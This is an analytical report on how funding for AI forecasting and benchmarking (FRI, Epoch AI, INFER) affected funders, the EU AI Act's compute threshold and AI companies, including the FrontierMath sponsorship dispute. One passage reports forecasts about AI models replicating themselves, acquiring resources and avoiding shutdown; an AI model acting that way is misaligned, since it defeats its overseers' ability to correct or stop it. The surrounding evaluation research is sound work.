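The best evidence that an outside grantee influenced the funder is Josh Rosenberg's statement that FRI's 2022 tournament partly inspired an Open Philanthropy request for proposals on better AI benchmarks. He says FRI heard this from the funder. The request is almost certainly the one on testing AI agents, systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out long tasks. Cotra (2023) announced it in *Two New Requests for Proposals* on 10 November 2023, alongside a call for other research on the effects of language models.

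The text of the request supports Rosenberg. Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks that could settle disputes between experts, and cited the tournament as evidence that existing ones could not. The third of participants who were most worried about AI put the chance of it causing human extinction by 2100 at 7.5%, and the least worried third put it at 0.01%. Yet both groups expected AI to score about 87% on MATH and 89% on MMLU, two standard tests, in 2030. Because their forecasts for the tests were so similar, the actual scores would not settle their disagreement about the risk.

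A follow-up project found a question that did divide the worried group from the sceptics. Participants estimated the chance that evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. The worried group said 28.3% and the sceptics said 1%, and the sceptics would become more worried if evaluators reached that conclusion. Open Philanthropy, which wanted to fund harder and more realistic tests, took this as preliminary evidence that such tests could change minds. It also thanked Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, for comments on a draft.

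The tournament's benchmark forecasts proved too low, but the tournament still helped Cotra and her colleagues design the request because it showed them what people disagreed about.

After the research, Coefficient Giving made $25 million in grants through the request, which it closed in July 2024. These included about $1 million to Princeton University for a software engineering benchmark. FRI and Metaculus received only about $630,000 between them, and projects like the tournament were not eligible. According to Coefficient Giving, the companion call closed after $2 million, part of which paid for an expert panel to forecast AI's abilities and economic effects. In 2025, the funder invited applications for up to $5 million each in Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*.

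However, other explanations for the funding are strong. The request begins with the surprising progress of models such as GPT-4. Open Philanthropy also cited several other critics of existing benchmarks and pointed to the agent tests METR had already built. It may well have funded such tests without the tournament.

If the tournament made the request 10% more likely, and the grants did 20% more good than whatever else the money would have paid for, the tournament's contribution would be worth about $500,000 of ordinary grants, or 2% of the $25 million. Both percentages are only illustrative, but partly influencing a large funding decision can easily be worth much less than the amount granted.

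### The growth in AI spending

Coefficient Giving reports that its commitments on AI have grown about sixfold in two years.

| Year | AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million so far |

The head of this work gives shorter timelines as the first reason. Many experts now think transformative AI could arrive within a few years, and the head's own timelines have also shortened, mainly because of rapid progress in AI's abilities, agents that write software, AI companies' revenue and daily use of AI. The list includes no survey or tournament. Epoch measures abilities and revenue, so its data may have contributed to those two items, but people could have learned about all four from newspapers.

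Berger's letter of March 2026 is better evidence that the research mattered. To show that progress wasn't slowing, he cited Epoch's Capabilities Index and METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. He also linked to FRI's study of its tournament as evidence that models were reaching benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters and experts had predicted. The forecasts helped him because they were wrong and FRI had recorded them. Without a record, people can easily convince themselves afterwards that they expected what happened. Berger admits that for several years he half expected AI progress to slow.

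The timing makes it harder to attribute the 2026 growth in AI giving to this research. In the same letter, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. AI giving is now on course to nearly triple, and Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Berger already had the evidence from Epoch, METR and FRI in March, so later events or better opportunities probably explain much of the rise. Staff also made grants faster, approving an initial $10 million for a new institute for mathematicians 12 days after first discussing it.

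Some of the growth in funding had little to do with forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive. Grants for technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Berger attributes this to more capable models, which had made experiments more productive, so the field now lacked money and people more than ideas. Coefficient Giving also expects a large increase in donations and wants organisations to be large enough to use them well. Smith reports that much of this money would come from the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI.

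Spending is rising in other areas too. Biosecurity grants have grown fivefold since 2024, and grants for global health and farm animals are growing significantly. Total giving was just over $1 billion in 2025 and is on track for $2 billion in 2026, and AI's share has risen from about a third to about half. Shorter timelines explain AI's larger share better than they explain the whole increase in spending.

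AI timeline forecasts have had one clear effect on how Coefficient Giving works. In 2025 Claire Zabel started a team to decide what the funder should do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, while its other AI teams continue to plan for a range of dates. Timeline forecasts ought to inform decisions like this, but the funder doesn't credit any particular forecast with it.

### The Forecasting Fund's closure and Epoch's renewal

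Coefficient Giving closed the Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026. Later that year, it renewed its support for Epoch AI with $68 million over three years, more than double what it had given Epoch in the previous four years. Epoch AI lists $22.7 million for October, which is presumably the first instalment because it is almost exactly a third of the total.

The funder gives no reason for closing the Forecasting Fund, but an obvious reading is that it has come to prefer measurement to judgement. It calls Epoch "a public source of truth on the trajectory of AI" and expects the money to roughly triple Epoch's capacity, with more benchmarking and data and new programmes on the economics of AI.

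Other explanations fit the same facts. Coefficient Giving may care more about whether a forecast concerns AI than about how researchers produce it, since Epoch specialises in AI and the Forecasting Fund had a wider remit. It may have closed the fund to free up staff, whose time it describes as the main limit on its growth. Or the closure may be largely administrative, with other funds now paying for similar work. FRI's three-year award dates from February 2025, so Coefficient Giving need not decide on a renewal until about 2028, whatever it thinks of FRI.

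Epoch's gain also looks smaller when compared with the growth of the AI budget. Its 2025 grants equalled about 2.4% of that year's AI spending. Its 2026 share is about 7% if all $68 million is counted as 2026 spending, but about 2.6% if only a third is. The second figure is probably too low, because other grants in the 2026 total also cover several years. It is therefore unclear how much Epoch's funding has grown relative to that of the funder's other AI grantees.

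Epoch's general support came from the funder's AI budget long before the Forecasting Fund closed, so the renewal of that support isn't evidence that the funder moved forecasting money to Epoch. Berger cited FRI's study two weeks after the funder announced the wind-down, so the funder's leaders were still reading such research. FRI's finding that AI had matched superforecasters came in July, too late to have caused the wind-down. But FRI had predicted this result the previous October, and the funder's staff may have been expecting it.

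Later grants will be more informative than the closure itself. If Coefficient Giving renews FRI's support from its AI budget but does not fund Metaculus's general questions, it probably objected to breadth. If both lose their funding while Epoch keeps growing, a preference for measurement is the better explanation. If forecasting grants continue at their old level, little will have changed except the name of the budget. Coefficient Giving could settle the matter sooner by publishing its reasons.

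## Use by governments and AI companies

Much of the promised value of forecasting depends on governments and AI companies, because they control far more money than philanthropists and can set rules that others have to follow. The best-documented case is the EU's threshold for training compute, which officials have explained by citing Epoch AI's data. Outside experts have also used the data to advise officials on applying the threshold, but the data probably did not determine where the EU set it.

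### Who chose the EU's threshold

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) said Brussels then became "the world's top AI regulator".

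The 10^25 figure was already in a negotiating text from December 2023. At a press conference that month, the Commission said the aim was to include important generative models, according to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*. It also indicated that negotiators had not discussed which existing models the figure covered. That would be odd if they had chosen it from Epoch's database, which lists estimates for individual models. But the Commission also wanted to show that it had not aimed the rules at particular companies, so it had a reason to avoid the subject.

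The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of official questions and answers, cites Epoch to support its statement that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. Epoch's cost study dates from 2024, so it cannot have influenced the threshold, which negotiators agreed on in 2023.

Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, later helped write *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study of the threshold for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The study says only that the EU "likely" chose 10^25 to capture the most advanced models of the time. Sevilla would presumably have known if Epoch's data had determined the number. Epoch may still have influenced the choice informally, because it had been publishing compute estimates since 2022 and anyone looking for such figures in 2023 could easily have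 found them.

### Measuring a model's compute

A threshold is useless unless developers can tell whether they have crossed it. There are two standard ways to estimate training compute, C. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is the most operations a chip can do per second, and U is the share of that maximum it achieves. The second starts from the model:

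C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values, and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trains on. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU's threshold. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

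Erben and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar results for models in Epoch's database whose developers had disclosed enough information. Both formulas also appear in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission says it took account of advice from a pool of experts at the Joint Research Centre, the same pool that produced Sevilla's study. This is the clearest documented link between Epoch's staff and the EU's rules.

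The link does not show that the rules would have been different without Epoch. For the second formula, the Commission cites a 2020 paper on how language models improve with scale. An AI industry group had also published measurement guidelines that largely agree with the study.

The Commission did not follow all of the study's advice. Erben and colleagues wanted developers to report estimates from both methods, but the Commission lets them use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. The researchers also argued against counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data (text written by another model), although they acknowledged that the law favors counting it. The Commission counts it unless the data is publicly accessible.

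Compute estimates had a more direct effect on a second, lower threshold. The Commission generally treats a model as "general-purpose" if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. To choose that figure, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight models with roughly a billion parameters, and its estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. It had proposed a different figure in a public consultation, but then dropped several of the example models because academics and research non-profits had trained them only for research. The Commission shows its calculations and does not credit an outside database. This is good evidence that compute estimates are useful to a regulator, but not that the Commission needed Epoch to make them.

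### How many models the rule covers

Epoch's data is most useful for predicting how many models a threshold will cover, and therefore how much work the regulator will have. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a project from a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, started from Epoch's estimates for April 2025 and extended the trends.

| Training compute | Public models, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
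|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Over 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Raising the threshold tenfold in April 2025 would have cut the number of models above it from about 30 to two. But by the end of 2028, the higher threshold would probably cover more models than the original one did in 2025.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, so that it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Training compute is growing so fast that the threshold would have to roughly double at each review. This is a policy recommendation, and Epoch says it does not make those as an organisation, but the study notes that its writers' employers do not necessarily endorse it.

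The forecasts are too uncertain for detailed planning, such as deciding how many staff a regulator should hire. In Erben and colleagues' projection, which also used Epoch's data, the number of models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 could be anywhere from 25 to 2,007.

Whether the EU should raise its compute threshold depends on which models it wants to cover, and better data would not settle that. A regulator that wants to cover every model with a given ability should lower the threshold as algorithms improve, because developers then need less compute to reach that ability. A regulator with a small staff that wants to study only the newest models should raise it.

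Politics also affects the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany pushed for a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the figure without reopening the law, and it planned to brief member states in September 2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The Commission had received the study's recommendation at least six months earlier.

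### Paid advice and citations

Epoch AI says it consulted for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2024/25 and provided paid "technical consultations" in 2026 to the EU AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The EU work came too late to affect the July 2025 guidelines, but it could have helped with enforcement or with plans for a new threshold. Epoch does not describe the advice, and it keeps some government work on sensitive subjects private.

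A paid contract is stronger evidence of demand than a citation, because officials can cite a free database without spending anything. But a contract doesn't show what officials did with the advice they paid for.

Citations are easier to find. Josh Rosenberg says that the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and which summarises the science for governments, prominently cites FRI's research. So do the AI Index, a yearly collection of AI statistics, and several RAND reports. These documents can bring a forecast to officials who don't visit FRI's website. But each forecast appears among hundreds of other findings, and nobody has traced a government decision to a citation of FRI's research.

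### FRI's claims about companies and security officials

Rosenberg's larger claims are about direct influence. The table separates what he has made public from what remains confidential.

| Claimed influence | Public | Confidential |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' policies on which safeguards stronger models need | FRI's work on biological risk and safeguards | Which companies, which decisions and what changed |
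| Senior US national security officials | ForecastBench's results, which interested some of them | Who they were, what FRI advised and whether they acted on it |
| US and UK government agencies | Presentations to the Congressional Budget Office, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the UK technology department | Most details of the work and its effects |

The claim about AI companies is the most plausible of the three. Their safety policies usually state which safeguards a model needs once it reaches a certain ability. FRI's biological risk study has nearly the same form. It tied the level of risk to a model's test results and estimated the effect of safeguards, so a company could use those estimates directly.

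One critic replied to Rosenberg that the companies' policies are poor, that companies ignore them when profits are at stake, and that they would probably be much the same without FRI. The critic also suspected that FRI had made the policies worse, because superforecasters in its 2022 tournament thought AI was very unlikely to cause human extinction. Rosenberg answered that FRI's work with companies has mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists broadly agree. This answers the concern about superforecasters, but it doesn't show whether FRI changed the policies. Only the companies could show that, perhaps by publishing an earlier draft of a policy alongside the final version.

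The evidence that national security officials use this research is weaker. Rosenberg reports that FRI's projection of when AI would match superforecasters "generated interest" among senior officials, but this does not show whether they went on to use AI forecasts in their work.

### What became of INFER

Open Philanthropy also funded a forecasting platform designed for government. It began as Foretell, a crowd-forecasting site at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In January 2022, Foretell became part of INFER, a larger programme at the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) (Russell, 2022, *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*). According to Maryland Today, one of INFER's aims was to give federal agencies forecasts about America's technological competitiveness, especially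 in AI.

ARLIS looked like a good choice because it is a government-funded research centre that already works with intelligence agencies. Open Philanthropy gave it $7,993,780 over two years to develop two forecasting platforms. INFER opened a public website, and its team hoped to expand to classified government sites where officials could ask about secret matters. When INFER moved to RAND in 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) still described the classified sites as a goal.

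RAND renamed INFER after itself and wanted it to become the world's leading crowd-forecasting organisation on policy questions. Open Philanthropy gave it another $3.4 million in August 2024. That December, nearly three years after INFER's launch, *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) still described the year's progress as groundwork for combining crowd forecasts with the work of RAND's experts. The following May, RAND (2025) repeated its ambition to lead the field.

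The programme has since ended. Only a read-only archive of the RAND Forecasting Initiative remains, and it gives no closing date or reason. Its 3,433 forecasters made 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions, 298 of which RAND scored. The two grants total about $11.4 million, or roughly $28,000 per question if all the money went to this platform. The actual cost per question is probably lower, because the ARLIS grant covered two platforms.

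A forecast that improved a major security decision would be cheap even at $28,000, but the archive contains questions and accuracy rankings and no record of which officials read the forecasts or what they did next. RAND says the crowd's estimates informed its own research and policy analysis, which is a more modest use than INFER's original one. The most direct attempt to build forecasting into the US government ended without public evidence that it changed a decision. The closure doesn't prove that officials had no interest, since RAND may have run out of money.

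### Why clients ignored accurate forecasts

Adam Siegel's company, Cultivate Labs, built and ran the platform for INFER and RAND. Siegel founded an earlier forecasting company, Inkling Markets, in 2006, and says the two firms have worked with more than 150 companies, government agencies and think tanks. In reply to Abramovitch's criticism of forecasting, he went through the records and found that clients had cancelled because too few employees took part or because leaders did not use the forecasts, and that none had cancelled because the forecasts were inaccurate or the software was inadequate.

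Siegel says he has watched organisations ignore strikingly accurate forecasts of product demand, late launches, budget overruns and competitors' behaviour. Managers would have had to admit a mistake or give up some control over a decision to act on these forecasts. They welcomed forecasts that supported what they already wanted. Employees noticed when nobody used their forecasts and had less reason to make them, so the two causes of cancellation were connected.

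He also defends the grants aimed at government. A forecasting company may need former senior officials on its staff just to arrange a meeting, and even after an agency agrees, contracting takes months and is sometimes impossible. This helps explain why INFER cost so much and suggests that an $8 million grant may never have been enough.

Siegel sold the software, and his company worked on projects that these grants paid for, so he has reasons to blame the customers instead of the product. Clients may also have given him polite excuses. A forecast can also be accurate but not useful, if no decision depends on the question it answers. Still, some of his evidence goes against his interests, because a seller of forecasts gains little by saying that his clients ignored them. These organisations had also chosen to try forecasting, so uptake elsewhere is probably lower.

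If he is right, funders have spent too much on accuracy. In the earlier example of a funder choosing between two programmes, a signal that was right 75% of the time was worth 0.24 units if the funder acted on it one time in five. Making the signal perfect would raise its value to 0.56. Persuading the funder to act on the original signal half the time would raise its value slightly more, to 0.60.

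### Making leaders act on a forecast

Siegel's first remedy is to put forecasts inside a wider analysis. He finds that senior people rarely think in exact probabilities. They think about a few possible futures, a few factors that could lead to each, and some decisions they expect to face. They can easily dismiss a bare estimate of 63% on a narrow question, but the same number can be persuasive as part of an account of what may happen and what to do about it. Siegel believes this makes a forecast harder to ignore but does not fully solve the problem. Cultivate Labs has been moving towards this kind of product for about two years, but he has not published evidence that clients act on it more often.

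Siegel also wants researchers to find ways for leaders to agree in advance how a forecast will change a decision. The funder in the example could commit to choosing Programme A if the forecast chance of early transformative AI rose above the break-even point of 46%, which would make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. He suggests funding studies of the few organisations that have made forecasts part of their decisions, to learn what they did differently.

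EU lawmakers decided in advance what a developer must do once a model's training compute passes 10^25 floating-point operations, so an estimate of that compute has legal consequences. A probability from a forecasting platform has no such consequences unless someone attaches them, and the managers Siegel describes, who ignore forecasts to protect their control, have little reason to do so.

Such commitments can also become outdated, as the EU's has. A leader who adopts one should set a review date and decide who must carry it out. The Commission had the power to update its threshold and plenty of advice to do so, but no deadline for deciding.

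## Possible harms and conflicts of interest

AI companies and investors can use forecasts and trend data as easily as regulators can. Some people who worry about AI therefore think this research may increase the danger it is supposed to reduce. The worry became a public dispute in 2025, when Epoch AI apologised for not disclosing OpenAI's funding of its mathematics benchmark, and three current and former Epoch researchers founded a company to automate all work.

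### How forecasts and benchmarks could add to the risk

Benchmarks may speed up AI development by showing developers what to improve. The blogger thezvi, in *You Better Mechanize*, quotes AI researcher Richard Ngo, who points out that staff at AI companies have often described good tests as a bottleneck. In December 2024, Ngo warned that publishing tests of how well AI can do AI research looks very similar to what someone would do to speed up that research.

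How much a benchmark helps a developer depends on who holds the questions and answers. If Epoch tests each finished model and publishes a score, the developer learns only how good that model is. A developer with its own copy can test many small experimental models, keep the changes that raise the score, and repeat. This can help the developer even if it never trains a model on the questions.

Trend data could speed up AI development by helping companies decide where to spend their computing power. Epoch AI accepts that many of its projects may advance the technology, and it has sold research to Sequoia on scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, built a talk about planning for more powerful AI around Epoch's Capabilities Index. The talk was partly about preparing for profound changes to society, which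 is the kind of use Epoch's donors hope for. Nobody has shown that these uses made AI advance faster.

Forecasts of rapid progress might also attract investment and push companies to race one another. The evidence for this is weak, because investors have better reasons to put money into AI, such as AI companies' revenues, which reached tens of billions of dollars in 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026). Even thezvi, who thinks faster progress is dangerous, no longer worries about extra money for AI development in general, only about which abilities it improves.

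Forecasts that understate AI risk could do harm if they are used to justify weak safeguards. Most biosecurity experts in FRI's study expected AI to match top virologists at least five years later than it did, so a company that timed its safeguards by their forecasts would have acted too late. There is no public evidence that any company did so. Forecasts that overstate the pace of AI progress could also do harm, by leading people to stop listening to warnings.

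Research that speeds up AI a little could still be worth funding if it helps people prepare. Suppose ten years remain before AI becomes dangerous, and the research makes all preparation 1% more effective. That gain would make up for about five weeks lost to faster AI progress. These figures are made up for illustration, and critics and defenders of this research disagree mainly about what the real figures are.

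### OpenAI's role in FrontierMath

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of unpublished problems, most of which would take a specialist hours to solve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, more than 60 mathematicians helped write them. They signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to discuss the problems by email. Most believed that only Epoch would use their work.

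OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI owns the problems and has the solutions to all but 50 of them. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model on 20 December. At the launch, OpenAI advertised a FrontierMath score of 25%, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. That day Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support", but the sentence did not mention that OpenAI had the benchmark's problems.

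The arrangement became widely known in January 2025, when a contractor described it in a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and blamed the contract. Under the contract, Epoch could tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, as long as it didn't name the company, but it told only some of them.

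Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Critics wanted the promise in writing, and one offered an even-money bet that OpenAI would refuse. They worried more about repeated testing during development, which the promise didn't cover. OpenAI denied using the problems to guide the development of o1 or o3. Outsiders can't check the denial, and it doesn't cover later models.

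The 50 withheld solutions were meant to allow an independent test. Besiroglu's apology implied that this set already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician wrote that the team was still developing it. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would still see the questions. Without the solutions, OpenAI cannot simply train a model on the answers, but it could pay mathematicians to solve the 50 problems. There is no evidence that it did.

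Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they start work. OpenAI later commissioned harder problems, and Epoch now states on the benchmark's web pages that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch also handled a later client, xAI, better. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* discloses that xAI paid for a test of Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and published the result, a score of 2% on the hardest problems.

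Keeping the problems private may also have delayed the discovery of errors in them. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June, Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Outside mathematicians might have caught many of these errors earlier, but publishing the problems would have let every company train on them. Epoch's contracts for 2026 include a "FrontierMath Data Audit" for OpenAI, which has therefore paid for both the benchmark and checks on it.

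A newer benchmark avoids part of the difficulty by using problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, so there is no answer key to give a sponsor. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that a computer must be able to check any proposed solution. A company with the checking program could still use it to guide development, and OpenAI has paid Epoch for work on such a program.

### Mechanize

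In April 2025 Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced Mechanize, a company whose stated goal is "the full automation of the economy". Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported that Barnett had already left Epoch and the other two would stay about another month. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces where AI models learn by trial and error. It described its possible market as all wages paid worldwide, about $60 trillion a year.

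This work resembles making benchmarks, since a task that a computer can grade can be used to measure a model or to train it. The investors included Nat Friedman, who had paid for FrontierMath's pilot, and Marcus Abramovitch, who a year later urged funders to stop paying for forecasting.

Many people in AI safety were angry. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a "traitor". Anthony Aguirre, who praised the founders' work at Epoch, expected the company to harm most workers and contribute to disaster. Ngo found it especially jarring that people who had made tests as a public good were using that work to speed up AI.

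Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also worries about superintelligence, was more favourable because he hoped that automating particular jobs would draw effort away from building a general superintelligence. Ngo replied that Mechanize wanted AI that could handle long tasks with no clear measure of success and coordinate with others, which made it one of the least specialised AI products he had heard of.

Critics also disagree about whether the founders betrayed anyone's trust. Oliver Habryka thinks Epoch had clearly presented safety as a priority. Tao Lin, who had talked to all three founders over several years, did not feel betrayed and said they had never seemed opposed to faster AI. In 2022 *Announcing Epoch* described the organisation's purpose as supporting AI strategy and improving forecasts of transformative AI, which is not a promise to slow AI down. But Epoch raised money and recruited among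 effective altruists, and Open Philanthropy paid it from a budget for AI risks, so donors had some reason to expect a shared aim.

The founders did not expect AI that could fully replace a remote worker until about 2040 to 2045, and saw automation mainly as a source of wealth. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that their critics have no standard argument. This may be fair in the debate over extinction, but it is not a response to donors who object to having funded the founders' earlier work.

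Grants helped pay for the time Mechanize's founders spent at Epoch, where they gained knowledge and a reputation. It is much less clear that Mechanize used anything Epoch had not published, or that it has brought dangerous AI closer. One critic looked for evidence and found that the founders had studied the effects of automating jobs while at Epoch, but found nothing to show that they had built tools to do it. Open Philanthropy has since increased its support.

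### Epoch's defence

Epoch AI says it is neutral on whether AI progress is good, and that it chooses projects for what they add to public understanding, whether they speed AI up or slow it down. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, personally supports faster development on balance, while worrying about concentrated power and giving a 15% chance that AI will turn out badly for people. Epoch's data is evidently useful to people on both sides, since *AI 2027* relied heavily on it to reach conclusions that Sevilla rejects.

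Epoch requires full editorial independence for work that it publishes. It also names its larger donors and clients, and has promised to disclose industry sponsorship and access to data. It refuses to lobby or recommend policies, so a client cannot hire it as an advocate. These rules are stricter than those it followed on FrontierMath. Editorial independence alone would not have prevented the dispute over that project, because Epoch was always free to publish the scores but not to name the sponsor.

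Of the 17 paid projects on Epoch AI's list, eight are for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Anthropic. The list doesn't include prices, so readers can't tell how much Epoch depends on the companies whose models it measures. Charging at least as much as industry consultants keeps donors from subsidising these clients, but it doesn't reduce the conflict of interest, because Epoch would lose more money by offending a client who pays more.

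Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It says these investments will bring in more money "in scenarios when our work matters most". If AI advances quickly, the shares should rise just as Epoch needs to do more. But Epoch could also profit from findings that make investors more optimistic about AI. One chart will probably not move a large company's share price, but the conflict is hard to judge because Epoch does not state how much it holds.

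### Dependence on one funder

Coefficient Giving supplied about 86% of the donations with published amounts that Epoch received in 2025, and about 98% of those listed for 2026. An organisation in this position might avoid findings that its funder would dislike. This could happen without any request from the funder, if researchers chose questions unlikely to produce such findings.

The public evidence is mostly against this. FRI published the superforecasters' very low estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, which challenges one of the funder's main reasons for spending on AI. Open Philanthropy gave the write-up a prize and later gave FRI a larger grant than before. Sevilla has said publicly that a violent AI takeover is not a great concern, and Coefficient Giving still renewed and increased its support for Epoch.

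Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of how the funder treated MIRI suggests the opposite, but it is one applicant's memory, and MIRI did a different kind of work. The record of successful grants also leaves out projects that researchers never proposed because they expected a refusal. A harder test of independence would come if Epoch or FRI concluded that money for measuring AI should go elsewhere.

More contracts would make Epoch less dependent on Coefficient Giving but more dependent on AI companies. New donors could help, but much of the new money Coefficient Giving expects would come from the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. People who became rich that way might also have a financial interest in what the research finds.

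### What a grant agreement could require

Funders can attach conditions even to general support. Public grant notices seldom describe the terms, so some of these conditions may already exist.

| Possible condition | Problem it addresses | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Name sponsors and reveal their access to data before contributors start work | Secret sponsorship | Some clients would refuse |
| Limit in writing how a sponsor may use a benchmark, including for tests during development | Help for AI developers | Outsiders can't easily check compliance |
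| Keep some questions that no developer has seen | Misleading scores | Questions lose their secrecy as developers' models take the test |
| Publish income from each AI company and the value of AI shares | Financial bias | Disclosure doesn't remove the bias |
| Bar departing staff from taking unpublished data or tools | Donors unknowingly supporting a start-up | Staff keep their skills and contacts |
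| Forbid the funder to end a grant because of a finding | Pressure from a dominant funder | The funder can still refuse the next application |

A written limit is useful even if compliance is hard to check. A FrontierMath contributor doubted that anyone could detect a breach, but another commenter replied that a company would face more legal risk if a whistleblower exposed one.

A funder should not require researchers to share its views on AI risk. Such a rule might have prevented the embarrassment over Mechanize, but it would make the forecasts less trustworthy, especially to people who don't agree with the funder.

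The simplest protection is for philanthropic funders to pay the full cost of sensitive work. Epoch says it approached several potential funders for FrontierMath before it made the agreement with OpenAI. A commenter roughly estimated that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Open Philanthropy had given Epoch $6.9 million in general support the year before, so a philanthropic funder could have afforded to pay for the benchmark and keep the problems from any AI company.
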